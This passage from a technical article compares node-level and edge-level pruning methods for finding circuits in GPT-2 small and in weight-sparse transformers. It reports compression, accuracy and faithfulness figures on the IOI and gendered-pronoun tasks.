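*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* tested this order by removing edges from circuits that its node search had found in GPT-2 small.

| | IOI: nodes only | IOI: then edges | Pronouns: nodes only | Pronouns: then edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges removed | 93.4% | 97.1% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| Logit difference | 7.92 | 6.45 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
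| KL divergence | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.351 | 0.371 |

Neither the IOI node circuit nor the gendered-pronoun one was a good substitute for an edge circuit. On IOI, the share of edges kept fell from 6.6% with the node circuit to 2.9% with the edge circuit, so 56% of the node circuit's edges were superfluous by this test. On gendered pronouns, the share fell from 4.8% to 1.2%, so 75% were superfluous. Both drops are less than four percentage points, but they are large relative to the share the node circuits kept.

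The node search did better as a way of narrowing down the candidates. The edge stage added only 1.34 GB to the memory requirement on IOI, and on pronouns it needed less memory than the node stage. Accuracy fell slightly on one task and rose on the other, and the KL divergence barely changed. The fall in logit difference on IOI may be an improvement, because GPT-2 small averaged about 3.6 on the original IOI prompts and both circuits probably have a larger logit difference than the model.

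However, the final circuits are much less faithful than those from Edge Pruning alone. On pronouns, Edge Pruning removed 98.9% of the edges with a KL divergence of 0.070, compared with 0.371 for the two-stage circuit of about the same size. The paper says that the added edge stage outperforms the baselines on edge compression, but it only equals Edge Pruning on pronouns, and DiscoGP removed more edges on IOI. Most of the drop in faithfulness had already occurred in the node stage, and the edge stage couldn't restore what had been removed. As noted earlier, the node stage also removed neurons and used a different training loss.

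Although the paper's main IOI circuit, which comes from a different run, is 95.8% accurate, the node search removed every attention head in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. These include at least eight of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, among them both previous token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. An edge search inside this circuit therefore cannot find the route from those two heads to the name movers. The node search may have removed these heads because it has a mask for each whole attention layer, so it can discard a few useful heads along with many useless ones. A weaker size penalty would keep more of the useful heads for the edge search.

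### Narrowing with edge scores instead

A researcher can also narrow an edge search without searching over nodes first. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast approximate method before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues tried this with edge attribution patching in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025). They scored every edge, discarded the lowest-scoring ones using a deliberately lenient threshold, and ran Edge Pruning on the rest. All three methods in their comparison removed about 94% of the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI.

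| Method | Time | Agreement with the hand-found circuit | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 4 s | 0.698 | 3.13 | – |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Both in sequence | 1,579 s | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid method uses attribution patching to remove only the clearly unimportant edges, then uses learned masks to select among the rest. It took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produced circuits of almost the same quality. Attribution patching alone lost some of the four S-inhibition heads when it was used to discard most edges, because their individual scores were low. The hybrid kept all four because it relied less on those scores.

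This is more promising than the node-first results, and there are reasons to expect an advantage. Edge scores don't cancel within a node, so a head with opposing edges can survive the first stage. That stage can also keep some of a head's edges and discard others. But Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one model, didn't tune the threshold, and didn't run a node-first search for comparison.

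They also used the attribution scores to set the starting values of the masks, as Mondorf and colleagues did in their competition entry. This is a safer way to use a rough first search than excluding edges, since training can still raise a mask that starts low. Node scores could be used in the same way, by giving the edges of low-scoring nodes lower starting values. This would save less computation than excluding those edges, because the edge search would still have to handle the whole graph.

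### Models with few connections

A node search comes closest to replacing an edge search when the model has few edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A node in these models is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream, which makes it much smaller than a head or an MLP layer. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

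The researchers learned masks only for nodes, replaced the removed nodes' activations with their means, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss on each of 20 simple tasks. They measured each circuit's size by counting its edges. Training had already removed most of the model's connections, so keeping a node added few edges. In an ordinary transformer, this measure would penalise a node search heavily, because every kept node connects to every later one.

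One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and only 9 of the 66 possible edges between them. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A node search was enough to reveal this wiring because so few connections remained to examine.

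On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The edges also seem easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have individual explanations, which isn't true of dense models.

Even so, the OpenAI researchers write that pruning edges directly would be ideal and that they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler. Their search also left some unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand. The larger obstacle is that training and running sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as it does for dense models of similar ability, which makes the approach impractical for the largest models.

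In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to get similar benefits from an existing dense model. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each intermediate unit between A and B reads from a few input dimensions and writes to a few output dimensions. They rank and ablate these units as nodes but measure the circuit's size by its read and write edges. At equal faithfulness to the original model, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from methods that train a separate replacement. As a control, they tested exact factorisations with dense matrices and found that factorising the weights alone doesn't account for the advantage.

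These edges connect a unit to dimensions of a matrix's input and output, not to other heads or MLP layers. In a dense model, many earlier components can write to the same dimension of the residual stream, so a unit with few read edges may still receive information from many sources. Finding out which sources matter requires an edge test between components.

### Where a node search fails

The clearest case where a node-level search isn't good enough is a node whose edges have opposing effects, as with duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 in the IOI circuit. The search may keep these heads if one effect is stronger, but it will underestimate their importance and can't show that each head's edges have opposing effects. The ratio should fall below 1 for both heads if the graph separates keys from values.

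Heads that serve several roles are harder to detect, because the ratio can be 1. In the earlier network with components A and B, A raises the output both directly and through B. Both edges help, so the check doesn't flag A, and a node search correctly identifies A as important. But a researcher who wants to explain only the route through B can't exclude the direct route by choosing nodes. Dividing a head into neurons helps if the two roles use different neurons, but not if two later components read the same ones. Even in the weight-sparse models, some nodes in the circuits for harder tasks were also used for other tasks.

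A node search also can't show how nodes are connected, however accurate it is. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* acknowledges that its masks don't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information, and proposes adding an edge search to find out.
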